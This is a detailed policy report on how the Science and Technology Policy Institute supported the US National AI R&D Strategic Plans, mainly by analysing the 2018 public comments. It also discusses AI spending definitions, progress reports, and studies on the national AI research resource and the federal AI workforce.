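# How the Science and Technology Policy Institute supported the US National AI R&amp;D Strategic Plans

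## Who writes the plan and where STPI fits

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the US government's priorities for federally funded research on artificial intelligence (AI). The first edition came out in October 2016, and updates followed in June 2019 and May 2023. Federal agencies coordinate research policy through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), whose committees produce the plan with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP can call on a research centre, the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), for support. For the 2019 update, OSTP asked STPI to analyse the public comments.

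Agency staff wrote all three editions of the plan, which is a separate job from analysing comments. The evidence for a direct STPI role comes from STPI's own annual report and concerns the 2019 update.

### Priorities without a budget

Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The government's computing research program had no working group to coordinate that spending. The officials who ordered the plan wanted a clear set of research priorities, weighted towards work that companies are unlikely to pay for. They relied on the usual public goods argument that a firm that funds basic research captures only part of the benefit, so firms together fund too little of it. The plan's numbered priorities are called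 "strategies", and the first edition had seven.

None of the strategies comes with funding. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the 2016 plan, wrote in the cover letter published with it by the National Science and Technology Council that agencies would continue to follow priorities suited to their own missions, legal authorities and budgets. They added that agencies would coordinate to keep the government's overall research portfolio consistent with the plan. Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, made a similar point in his introduction to the council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). He wrote that it sets "an expectation for the overall portfolio" but no specific research agenda for agencies.

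Money for AI research comes through the president's budget request and Congress's appropriations. An executive order of February 2019 brought planning and budgeting closer together by directing the heads of agencies that perform or fund AI research to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals. But that instruction came from the president, and an agency could follow it without funding any particular strategy in the plan. The plan also has no regulatory force. The 2019 and 2023 editions cover only research and leave rules for the use of AI to other documents.

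The strategies have been stable. The table gives them in their 2023 wording.

| No. | Strategy | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 2 | Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 3 | Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
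| 4 | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 5 | Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 6 | Measure and evaluate AI systems through standards and benchmarks | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 7 | Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | 2016, 2019, 2023 |
| 8 | Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | 2019, 2023 |
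| 9 | Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | 2023 |

Only two of the original seven strategy titles changed. Strategy 1 gained the words "fundamental and responsible" in 2023, and Strategy 6 no longer refers to AI "technologies". The text under the titles changed more, as the later history of Strategy 4 shows. The 2019 update kept almost all of the 2016 text and added new material in shaded boxes above it. The 2023 update incorporated passages from both earlier editions into a revised text.

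### OSTP, the NSTC and NITRD

The committees behind the plan overlap heavily in membership. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a background paper for Congress, describes how they are organized. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. A 1993 executive order established the NSTC, whose members represent the departments and agencies with large scientific responsibilities. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of the NSTC's committees and do its administrative work. In 2023, Arati Prabhakar was director of OSTP, chair of the NSTC and chair of the NSTC's Select Committee on AI.

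The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) works on AI at three levels, according to the 2019 edition of the plan. The Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main agencies that do AI research, advises the White House on priorities. Below it is the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, made up of agency AI leaders and administrators, whose duties include creating and maintaining the plan. Research program managers and technical experts sit on the AI R&D Interagency Working Group, which led the work on the 2019 update.

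That working group belongs to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD's National Coordination Office, which has a small permanent staff, publishes notices, collects responses and supplies the working group's technical coordinator. The working group dates from 2018, and NITRD counts 32 agencies as participants. A temporary NITRD task force filled its role for the 2016 edition, in which the Select Committee had no part.

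### STPI's legal basis and duties

STPI is not part of this committee structure. It is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run organization that does long-term research or analysis for the government. Congress created it as the Critical Technologies Institute in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991, and gave it its present name and duties in the 1998 National Science Foundation authorization act.

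The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation, has run STPI since 2003. STPI is sponsored through the National Science Foundation, according to its director, Kristen Kulinowski, in STPI's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). IDA runs two other FFRDCs, one of which supports the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

OSTP is STPI's main sponsor in that it sets most of the questions STPI works on, but the National Science Foundation provides the funding. Blevins counts this funding as indirect support for OSTP, whose own appropriation for fiscal year 2023 was $7.96 million. STPI also does work for other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Department of Energy.

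The 1998 law gives STPI four duties, which the Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2019* (2021) lists:

- to gather timely and reliable information on important developments in research, in the United States and abroad;
- to analyse and interpret that information, with particular attention to the federal research portfolio where it bears on several agencies or on the whole country;
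- to start studies of the options for keeping the United States strong in science and technology over the long term;
- to give technical support, when the director of OSTP asks for it, to the president's council of outside science advisers and to interagency committees concerned with science and technology.

The duty to support interagency committees fits the plan most closely, since the Select Committee and the two groups below it are all interagency bodies. Analysing public comments for them can fall under that duty, and also under the duty to analyse information about the federal portfolio, because the comments are about what that portfolio should contain. Neither duty mentions public comments, and STPI did not specify in its annual report which duty applied, so linking the analysis to either one is an interpretation of the law's wording.

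STPI can support a committee, however, only if the director of OSTP requests it. In practice this condition is easy to meet, since STPI's researchers often meet with OSTP's director and staff, and the institute describes its tasking process as flexible. Kulinowski also wrote in 2024 that STPI had helped OSTP support NITRD's coordination office, but did not connect that help to the plan.

### The 2019 update from order to publication

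In August 2018 the White House directed the Select Committee to refresh the 2016 plan. The first public step was a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting comments on an agency's questions. NITRD's coordination office published it for the Select Committee on 26 September, and according to NITRD the comment period ran until 26 October. The committee asked whether and how the seven strategies should be revised or replaced. Researchers, research organisations, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals sent nearly 50 responses. Agencies that perform or fund AI research made separate assessments.

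At this point OSTP asked STPI to analyse the responses to the RFI against the plan's strategies. IDA, STPI's parent organisation, also wrote a response. *RFI Response* (Haugh, Kaminski and colleagues, 2018) was written at IDA's Systems and Analyses Center, the FFRDC that works for the defense secretary's office. IDA dates the document November 2018, after the comment period had closed, so it is uncertain whether it was among the responses STPI analysed.

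The Select Committee, the subcommittee and the working group then reviewed what the public and the agencies had sent. Several respondents endorsed each of the seven strategies, and nobody asked to remove any. Many wanted the government to work more closely with companies because private AI research was growing so fast, and the committees added Strategy 8 in response. It is hard to tell how much STPI's analysis of the comments contributed to this change, because the officials did not mention STPI when they described their review.

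A team of 22 agency staff wrote the text. It appeared in June 2019 as a report by the Select Committee, with a covering letter from Kratsios, about ten months after the order to begin.

The other two editions followed roughly the same path, but the committees gathered evidence somewhat differently. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI ordered the 2016 plan on 15 June, and the NITRD task force had a draft by September. There was no time for an RFI about the plan itself, so the task force drew on a broader one, in which OSTP had asked how the country should prepare for AI. That RFI received 161 responses, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group. The task force also used a data call, a request for agencies to report their programs or spending in a common format. The White House budget office ran the call, which covered every agency that invests in information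 technology research.

The request for information (RFI) for the third edition went out on 2 February 2022 and drew more than 60 responses. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) names OSTP as the issuer, while NITRD lists the RFI among the activities its AI working group coordinated. The plan was published fifteen months after the RFI.

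STPI's work for other NSTC committees suggests that OSTP could bring it in at several of these stages. In fiscal year 2019, STPI reported designing and running a data call on federal ocean data and helping to write a national strategy on space weather. Five years later, it analysed the responses to an RFI on environmental justice research. Reading comments for a committee is thus regular work for STPI. For the AI plan, STPI reported having a task only at the comment stage in 2018 and 2019.

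### Names in the credits

The front matter of the 2023 edition lists the people responsible for the plan, including the chair of the NSTC, the chairs of the Select Committee, the two subcommittees and the working group, and a writing team of 27, all with federal affiliations. Ten of the writers are from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The rest come from other federal bodies, including the National Institutes of Health, the State Department, the Department of Agriculture and the Missile Defense Agency. None of the 27 is from OSTP, although an OSTP adviser co-chaired the subcommittee that maintains the plan.

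The earlier credits are much the same. The 2016 edition lists a task force of 13, including its technical coordinator, and credits 17 others with helping to write, edit and review it. Two of the 22 writers in 2019 were from OSTP. A few people worked on every edition. Faisal D'Souza of the NITRD coordination office, for example, was technical coordinator of the 2016 task force and a member of both later writing teams.

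Nobody from STPI or IDA appears in the credits of any edition. This is good evidence that their staff did not write the plans, but weak evidence that they did not help, since STPI worked on the comments for the 2019 update and was not named in it. The missing names in 2016 and 2023 therefore do not rule out similar help, though they give no reason to assume it.

In its annual report for 2019, the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) said it had provided "writing team support" and draft materials for another NSTC document, the five-year federal plan for science and engineering education. For the AI plan, it reported only analyzing comments. If STPI had also helped draft the AI plan, it would probably have said so.

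## How public comments were analysed

STPI sorted the comments for the 2019 update into categories from two earlier government documents and counted the terms that respondents used. The method suited a small set of documents and a tight schedule. It gave OSTP an organised summary of what respondents wanted, but it could not show which suggestions were good or whether respondents represented anyone besides themselves.

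### The 2018 request and who answered it

The September 2018 RFI, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), let respondents propose adding, removing or changing strategies. They could also comment on how the government had carried out the seven existing strategies, which the notice listed by title, or on how it should do so in future. Each person or institution could send one response of up to ten pages.

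Sources differ on the number of responses. The 2019 plan reports nearly 50, while Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Arrives This Spring*, from December 2018, reports "hundreds of comments". The list that NITRD posted has 46 entries, which fits the plan's figure. Bloomberg's reporter may have been counting individual points, since one response can contain dozens.

Even 46 is not an exact count of organisations. IBM has two entries, despite the limit of one per institution, and the Association for Computing Machinery and two other societies each responded alone and then again in a joint response. The list may also be incomplete. *Response to NITRD, NCO, NSF Request for Information*, by a group of physicists, Pedro, Tran and colleagues (2018), addressed the same questions but is not on the list, though it is unclear whether they sent it.

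The list includes ten companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip designer Arm. Most of the rest are professional societies, business associations, universities and think tanks. Only four entries are in an individual's name, and none is from a labour union.

### What STPI did with the responses

STPI's account of the job is one paragraph in its annual report for fiscal year 2019. OSTP asked for three things, according to the Science and Technology Policy Institute: an analysis of the responses by the plan's seven strategies, an analysis by six "priorities" from the report on a 2018 White House AI summit, and a count of how often terms occurred. STPI then grouped the results into seven areas:

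- workforce
- data diversity
- bias
- privacy
- research planning
- public-private partnerships
- investment

Sorting text in this way is called coding. An analyst reads a response, marks each suggestion and assigns it to a category, so that suggestions from different respondents can be compared and counted. STPI did not explain its rules in the annual report, so it is unknown whether a passage could go into two categories, or whether two people coded the same response to check that they agreed. The report's paragraph also has no figures, so the seven areas cannot be ranked.

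STPI did not name the six priorities. They are almost certainly the six headings of a fact sheet on the administration's AI policy in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018):

- prioritizing funding for AI research and development
- removing barriers to AI innovation
- training the future American workforce
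- achieving strategic military advantage
- leveraging AI for government services
- leading international AI negotiations

OSTP did not number these headings or call them priorities, so the match is an inference. The report's other list, which gives conclusions from the summit's discussions, has only four items.

Using both lists made the analysis broader, because the seven strategies are mostly research topics and the six summit headings are policy aims. The lists overlap clearly only on research funding and the workforce. Requests for lighter regulation, for example, fitted the heading "removing barriers" but had no obvious place among the strategies, while comments on ethics or benchmarks came under a strategy only. STPI evidently did not confine its findings to the categories that OSTP had given it, since one of its seven areas is public-private partnerships, which had no category of their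 own on either list.

### Coding one response

The table uses the two lists to code five suggestions from the response by the Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank that studies data policy. The coding is illustrative and was not done by STPI.

| Suggestion | 2016 strategy | Summit priority | Closest of STPI's areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should spend more on basic and applied AI research | 1 (long-term investment) | Research funding | Investment |
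| The plan should cover how AI systems work with one another, as well as with people | 2 (human-AI collaboration) | None | None |
| Agencies should build public datasets of faces that reflect the country's diversity | 5 (datasets) and 3 (ethics) | None, or government services | Data diversity, bias |
| NITRD should fund research on ways for companies and the government to share data | 5 (datasets) | None, or government services | Public-private partnerships, privacy |
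| The government should offer awards to young AI researchers who stay at universities | 7 (workforce) | Workforce training | Workforce |

Several coding choices for this response are debatable, even though the think tank arranged it under the seven strategy titles. The think tank put its suggestion about AI systems working together under Strategy 2, but that strategy is about people and machines. Another coder could choose Strategy 6, because systems from different makers need common standards to work together. The face datasets belong under two strategies, and a rule allowing only one would hide either the data problem or the bias problem. They might also fit the summit heading on government services, where OSTP mentioned sharing federal data with the public.

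Coding also leaves out the evidence behind a suggestion, so a tally counts a request backed by evidence the same as one without any. The think tank, for example, supported its call for more money by comparing the $122 million a year that the National Science Foundation spent on core AI research with another $174 million of proposals that the agency had rated competitive or better but lacked the budget to fund in 2017.

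### Counting words and counting responses

Term counts have a different weakness, which is that one long response can outweigh many short ones. Suppose ten organisations respond. One sends 5,000 words, uses "privacy" 40 times and does not mention the workforce. The other nine send 500 words each, use "workforce" three times each and never mention privacy. The total is 40 for "privacy" and 27 for "workforce", although only one organisation mentioned privacy.

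| Measure | "Privacy" | "Workforce" |
|---|---|---|
| Total uses | 40 | 27 |
| Responses that use the word | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Uses per 1,000 words, averaged over the ten responses | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Privacy looks like the main concern by total uses, although only one organisation raised it. Counting the responses that mention a topic corrects this, because each organisation adds at most one to the total, however much it writes. Averaging the rates also corrects it and keeps some information about emphasis. STPI did not specify which measure it used. The ten-page limit would have reduced the distortion in 2018 but not removed it.

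Counting responses gives a passing mention the same weight as five pages of argument, and a joint response from four societies the same weight as one from a single person. Counting words cannot distinguish support from opposition. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used "transparency" five times in a passage arguing mainly that transparency guarantees neither accurate nor unbiased results. A term count would record this as interest in transparency. Someone has to read the passage to see that the think tank wanted research on other ways to hold the operators of AI systems accountable.

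### A second reading of the same responses

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, later released a memo on the same responses, *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, which has no named author. It mentions the June 2019 plan as already published, so it was not an input to that plan. The memo is useful for checking STPI's findings because it has notes on 42 separate responses. The four responses it leaves out are the joint response, one of IBM's two, and those of the Computing Community Consortium and an individual, Michael DeKort.

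The memo's nine main themes partly match STPI's seven areas. Both analyses include the workforce, bias, better data and cooperation between government and companies. Privacy is one of STPI's areas but not one of the memo's main themes, although the memo mentions it in its trends for medical organisations and in its notes on several responses, including those of IBM and the software company Workday. The memo gives more prominence to adopting AI quickly, removing government obstacles, and making AI systems work with one another.

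The two readings agree on four themes, so those themes were probably prominent in the responses, but this agreement does not make the exact counts reliable. The memo lists nine respondents under workforce needs but omits MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, although the notes on MITRE's response include a call to fix the AI skills gap. It also omits the American Meteorological Society, which asked for more workforce development. For its first theme, public-private collaboration, the memo lists no respondents.

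### Where the method is weak and where it is useful

Coding comments by categories taken from an old plan tends to make that plan look well supported. NITRD printed the seven strategy titles in its notice, and some respondents worked down the list. The NSCAI memo's notes on the American Medical Association's response repeat six of the seven titles almost word for word. When an analyst codes such responses by the same titles, every strategy appears to have support, partly because of the way NITRD put the question.

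Suggestions about how to run the plan are the easiest to overlook because none of the seven strategies covers them. MITRE wanted the government to turn the strategies into specific outcomes, give each outcome a lead agency, and check agencies' budget requests against the outcomes. The American Medical Informatics Association asked for annual reports from cabinet departments on how their research served the plan. STPI may have put such suggestions in its "research planning" area, but its one-paragraph account does not make this clear.

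The respondents were also self-selected. Many were universities, companies and societies whose members stand to gain from federal research money, so they could be expected to respond positively and had little reason to ask the government to drop a research priority. Nobody called for removing a strategy, but this is weak evidence that all seven deserved to stay. Lynne Parker, then OSTP's assistant director for AI, told a conference in December 2018 that most of the feedback was positive and that "we don't really need to overhaul the plan", Federal News Network reported.

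How often respondents make a suggestion is also a poor guide to its merit. In the commission's notes, only MITRE proposed a lead agency for each outcome. The idea would rank near the bottom by frequency, but it addressed a real gap, since the plan leaves each agency free to follow its own priorities. Many respondents can also suggest something that the government already does.

There is still a good case for the method because it is fast and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had little time. The Select Committee discussed a summary of the responses on 30 November, five weeks after the deadline, according to OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). OSTP did not name the summary's author. STPI is an obvious candidate, but its authorship is unconfirmed. At up to ten pages each, the 46 responses come to no more than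 460 pages, so a few analysts could read everything and use the term counts as a cross-check.

Coding also lets an official who doubts a finding go back to the passages behind it, and because NITRD posted the responses, outsiders can at least check the broad themes. Most importantly, the categories suited the committee's task. It had to decide whether to keep, change or replace each strategy, and a summary arranged by strategy grouped the comments relevant to each choice. A more open search for themes might have found more new ideas, but officials would then have had to connect them to the plan themselves.

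### Where the eighth strategy came from

Strategy 8, on public-private partnerships, is where the comments and the plan agree most clearly. It is one of STPI's seven areas and the first theme in the commission's memo, and the 2019 plan presents it as a result of the responses. MeriTalk's *Industry Wants More Detail on AI R&D Plan* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted "consistent dialogues" between government and companies. MITRE argued that a truly national plan had to include investment from outside government. On a generous reading, the commission's notes record a request for closer work with the private sector in 11 of the 42 responses, eight of them from companies or industry groups.

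The idea predated the comments, however. Participants at the May 2018 summit, four months before the RFI, discussed stronger public-private partnerships "to accelerate AI R&D", in the words of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Strategy 8 has a very similar title, "Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI". The White House also used the summit to create the Select Committee, which later ordered the update. One of the committee's original tasks was to consider federal partnerships with industry and academia.

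Parker gave another reason for changing the plan. She said in December that the government could not ignore how much industry was investing, and concluded that federal money should go to problems the market would not solve. She was arguing for dividing the work with companies, which differs slightly from collaborating with them.

The officials made the decision, so their own explanation is evidence that the comments mattered. But the comments may have persuaded the committees to add a strategy, or they may have given public support to one that officials already favoured. A draft from before October 2018 would help show which happened. On the evidence available, the comments probably strengthened an existing idea.

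The Niskanen Center, a think tank, also asked for an eighth strategy, on legal and regulatory barriers to AI. The administration was keen to remove such barriers, and its summit report used "removing barriers" as a heading. But the committees left regulation out of the plan because they had limited it to research.

### A response from STPI's parent organisation

NITRD's list includes an institutional response from IDA's Systems and Analyses Center, so STPI probably analysed it, although IDA's catalogue dates its version, by Haugh and colleagues, to November 2018. If STPI did analyse the response, it coded a comment from another part of IDA, its parent organisation.

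STPI did not mention this connection in its annual report, though it was worth disclosing. The connection is not evidence of bias. The two centres are separate FFRDCs with different sponsors, and the catalogue lists eight authors from the defense centre's information technology division. Nothing shows that STPI's analysts helped to write the response or gave it extra weight. One response in 46 could also have little effect on a count. It could have more influence on a written summary, where an analyst chooses which suggestions to describe. The usual safeguard is to have someone else check how that response was handled.

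According to the commission's notes, the IDA authors wanted the government to identify, among other things, nationally important research that companies and universities were unlikely to take up. That was already the main argument of the 2016 plan, so it would have been hard for STPI to bias the result by favouring it.

### Later rounds and newer tools

The Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2022* (2022) describes six analyses of other RFIs, but no analysis of the comments for the third edition of the AI plan, whose RFI went out that year. It is also unclear who analysed the 161 responses to the broader 2016 RFI. The report does show STPI refining its approach. For an RFI on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, STPI arranged the themes by type of organisation. Doing the same with the 2018 AI comments would have shown whether the demand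 for partnerships came mainly from companies.

Reading every response is impractical when there are thousands. In early 2025 OSTP received 10,068 submissions on a planned AI Action Plan, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to analyse them. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (IFP, 2025) describes the process. IFP identified the 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. It extracted 4,784 recommendations, tagged each with one or more of 20 topics, and recorded which agency it was aimed at. IFP then published the results in a searchable database.

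IFP drew its topics from the recommendations themselves rather than from an old plan's headings, which could have hidden new themes. It also analysed units smaller than a whole response, so it could count one submission under several topics and still keep its proposals separate.

The choice of what to count mattered even more than in 2018. About 93% of the 10,068 submissions came from individuals, and around 95% of those were about AI and copyright, so a count of submissions would have put copyright far ahead of every other topic, with roughly 8,800. In IFP's count of recommendations, the leading topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Most of the individual messages were very short and hostile, and contained little that IFP could treat as a proposal. A count of recommendations therefore plays down how many people were upset about copyright.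 It also favours organisations that send long lists, much as raw term counts favour long responses. IFP's announcement does not include an error rate for the AI extraction, so readers would need to check a sample against the original submissions before relying on a particular total.

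## What was known about federal AI research

Officials could learn from public comments what respondents wanted, but not what agencies already funded. For that they needed the agencies' own accounts of their programs and spending, which NITRD collects. STPI's studies covered what AI researchers and the government lacked, mainly computing power, data and trained people, but STPI finished only one of its four main studies before the 2023 edition came out.

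### How agencies count AI spending

The 2016 edition gave a spending figure for only one year, $1.1 billion for 2015. The regular series begins with fiscal year 2018, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* describes work with agencies in connection with the 2019 edition, which suggests that regular reporting started around then. If so, it started too late to be much help in writing that edition.

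The figures come from a yearly data call on computing research. Agencies divide the money among "program component areas", which are budget categories such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity. The council uses "core AI" for research that is mainly about AI, which goes in the AI category. Research that involves AI but is mainly about something else stays in another category and is counted separately as "AI crosscut". There is no crosscut figure for 2018, so the total that includes crosscut research starts a year later than the core AI total.

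Whether spending counts as core AI depends largely on what agency staff decide a project is mainly about. Suppose an agency spends $10 million on farm machines that learn to steer themselves. The money is core AI if staff see this as an AI project, but if they see the same research as robotics, only the wider total can include it.

The two definitions give very different totals for fiscal year 2025, as the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) shows. (NAIIO is the National AI Initiative Office, which is part of OSTP.)

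| What counts as AI spending | Requested for 2025 | Share of all NITRD research |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI only | $1.95 billion | 17% |
| Core AI and AI crosscut | $3.3 billion | About 30% |

The narrow definition leaves out about two-fifths of the wider total. The apparent growth since 2015 also depends on the definition, as the wider total is three times that year's $1.1 billion, while core AI is less than double. Neither comparison is reliable, because the 2015 figure predates both definitions and the 2025 figures are the president's request, which may differ from what Congress provided.

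Each yearly supplement gives actual spending for one year, the money Congress has approved for the next, and the request for the year after. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, spent $335 million on core AI in 2023, with $347 million approved for 2024 and $314 million requested for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council reported a 6.5% rise in the AI request for all agencies, but this compares the request only with the previous request.

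Some agencies barely appear in the core figure. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reported $16.3 million a year, all of it in a category on how people interact with computers, so the core figure would leave out any AI research the agency funds. Both totals also exclude classified research.

### What the two progress reports found

Agencies sort their programs by the plan's strategies in a separate exercise, and two progress reports present the results. OSTP released the first on 20 November 2019, five months after the plan's 2019 edition, according to a press release reproduced in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019). The report highlights work by 23 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*, and arranges it by strategy, sector and then agency.

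NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* page gives three main messages: that the government funds a wide range of AI research, that the country benefits from having many agencies with different missions do so, and that the research has led to important breakthroughs. None is about a gap or a failure. The agencies were describing their own programs, which they knew best but also had an interest in presenting well. Henry Kautz, a division director at the National Science Foundation, wrote in an email accompanying the press release that his division and the foundation's computing directorate were "deeply involved" in creating the report.

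The second report came out in July 2024, fourteen months after the 2023 edition. In it, the National Science and Technology Council marks which of 21 agencies or agency offices work on each strategy. Strategy 1, on long-term research, has the most marks, with 18. Strategy 4, on safety and security, and Strategy 6, on standards and benchmarks, have the fewest, with 11 each.

Each of these marks means "some level of effort", so a small pilot counts the same as a program worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The categories are also loose. Under Strategy 1, which covers fundamental and responsible research, the Census Bureau lists software that compares satellite images to find changes in housing. That is closer to a practical tool for the 2030 census than to fundamental research.

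The council concluded that agencies had responded comprehensively to the 2023 edition, but its table shows only that at least 11 agencies do some work on each strategy. The table has no dollar amounts, and the budget tables use categories that do not match the strategies. A planner could learn, for example, that the Department of Veterans Affairs works on AI safety and security, but not how much it spends on them.

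Both reports came out after the editions whose strategies they follow. The first could still have helped with the 2023 edition, mainly as a list of existing programs. The second could help only with a later edition. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires an update every three years.

### STPI's studies of what researchers lack

STPI's studies dealt with narrower questions, most of which came from Congress. The table matches each study to the most relevant strategy. The matches are an interpretation, since STPI did not assign the studies to strategies in its annual reports or describe any of them as work for the plan.

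| Subject | Method | Product and user | Strategy | Before the 2023 edition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of a national AI research resource | Literature, expert interviews, case studies | Four papers and help with two reports, for a federal task force | 5 (shared data and computing) | Yes |
| Needs of the resource's potential users | Analysis of responses to an RFI | Briefing and report, for the National Science Foundation | 5 | No |
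| AI research capacity at universities | Publication data, interviews, literature, public data on universities | Study for the National Science Foundation | 7 (workforce) and 5 | No |
| Federal AI workforce and a scholarship program | Personnel records, job postings, interviews, degree data | Three reports, for the National Science Foundation | 7 | No |

The first study concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared supply of computing, data and tools for AI researchers. In the 2020 act, Congress asked for a task force to decide whether the country should build one and how. STPI's background papers covered four topics, listed in the Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2021* (2022):

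- who should own and run the resource
- how to keep it secure and control access
- what testing facilities it should include
- how to pay for it over time and work with partners

STPI delivered the paper on ownership in fiscal year 2021 and finished the one on funding and partners the following year. Its researchers also helped compile the task force's interim and final reports.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The task force found that access to large amounts of data and computing power had become concentrated in big companies, wealthy universities and national laboratories. It proposed a national research resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources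 in three rounds of $750 million. A single agency would host the national resource, an independent organisation would run it day to day, and users would work in either an open zone or a more secure one.

These proposals address the same topics as STPI's papers, but it is hard to tell how much the papers influenced them. The task force also consulted 65 experts and considered responses to two requests for information.

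The report was available four months before the 2023 edition of the plan. By July 2024, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who co-chaired the task force, and Elham Tabassi, one of its members, were both co-chairs of the subcommittee that maintains the plan. STPI's work on computing, though meant for the task force, could therefore have reached the plan's writers indirectly.

STPI continued to work on the NAIRR after the task force finished, assessing for the National Science Foundation which existing resources could be combined to meet the project's goals. The foundation announced a pilot on 24 January 2024 and asked potential users for comments. STPI says it analysed these, presented the results in July and delivered a report in October. These comments are more direct evidence of what researchers need than the 2018 comments on the whole plan, because the question was narrower. STPI's annual report does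 not give the number of responses or the findings.

### Universities and the federal workforce

The study of research capacity came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. STPI had to identify the universities that produce significant AI research, explain what makes this possible, and work out how other universities could do the same. It also looked at where these universities are and how they bring more people into AI research.

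Publication data can show where AI research happens, but not what a poorly equipped university could do with more computing power. In an earlier project for OSTP, the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) noted that the relative importance of a researcher or country can vary greatly with how analysts calculate it. Interviews with university leaders and researchers could fill some of these gaps. STPI described the study's methods in its 2024 annual report but gave no results, so readers cannot learn from it which universities lead or what the others lack.

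Much more is public about the workforce. The same law required a report on whether the government needed a scholarship program for AI students, who would work for it after graduating. STPI gave the National Science Foundation preliminary findings on 20 September 2023, four months after the plan's third edition (Science and Technology Policy Institute, *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2023*, 2024). It then wrote three reports, on the federal AI workforce, universities' capacity to train graduates, and the need for scholarships.

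The National Science Foundation (2024) used them in its report to Congress, which acknowledges STPI's background research. It does not separate STPI's figures from the foundation's own, but the three subjects match, so much of the evidence is probably STPI's. The main estimates are:

- At least 10,000 federal staff work with AI or have specific AI skills.
- If the AI workforce grows by 17.6% in five years, agencies will need to hire about 730 to 1,100 AI workers in 2028.
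- If it doubles instead, they will need to hire about 2,300 to 3,400.
- At least 118 universities and colleges offer AI programs, 169 in all, and 54% of the programs are at institutions with the highest level of research activity.

The hiring figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they differ threefold because they assume different growth rates. The count of current staff is also approximate. Federal personnel records had no code for AI work, so the analysts had to infer the number from occupations, job postings and online profiles.

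Estimates of the AI workforce depend on definitions even more than the spending figures do. The National Science Foundation compared earlier estimates for the whole US. One study put the AI workforce at 9% of US workers by counting everyone in an occupation that could contribute to AI development. Another put it at 0.36% by estimating the number of workers with at least one AI skill.

The foundation concluded that the government needed the scholarships, mainly because it expected too few people with master's degrees and doctorates to enter federal service. Some of the evidence for this is weak, as only five of the 11 university interviewees called the scholarships an important incentive for students to choose government work.

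The study also only partly fits Strategy 7, which is about the people who do AI research across the country. Most of its estimates are about government staff, many of whom use AI without doing research. The finding most relevant to the plan is that universities told the foundation their main obstacle to expanding AI education was hiring and keeping faculty, so a shortage of people with doctorates limits how many more the country can train.

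### Gaps in the evidence

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) is not known to have reviewed federal AI research for the plan itself. Its closest study was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wanted to know how federal research on AI and nanotechnology reaches the market. STPI reported that it followed federally funded researchers and organisations forward in time to see what came of their work, and traced successful products back to find the government's part in them. These methods measure the results of past research, but they would not show which of the plan's strategies were underfunded.

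There may be an unpublished review, since STPI promises its sponsors "complete discretion". STPI says that by fiscal year 2024 it was also helping the president's council of outside science advisers review the NITRD program, but that was too late for the 2023 edition of the plan.

Unmet demand for funding is hard to measure from this evidence. Spending reports cover only what agencies fund, so they leave out good proposals that agencies turned down. The think tank that compared the National Science Foundation's funded and unfunded AI proposals in 2018 came closer to measuring a shortage, but it covered only one agency and one year.

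The National Science and Technology Council also had no category for AI safety among its 12 main budget categories for 2025. Safety research could be counted under AI, robotics, or cybersecurity and privacy, which had a request of $778 million but covers computing in general. The 11 marks for Strategy 4 have no amounts attached and combine safety with security, so they can't be used to work out spending on safety research.

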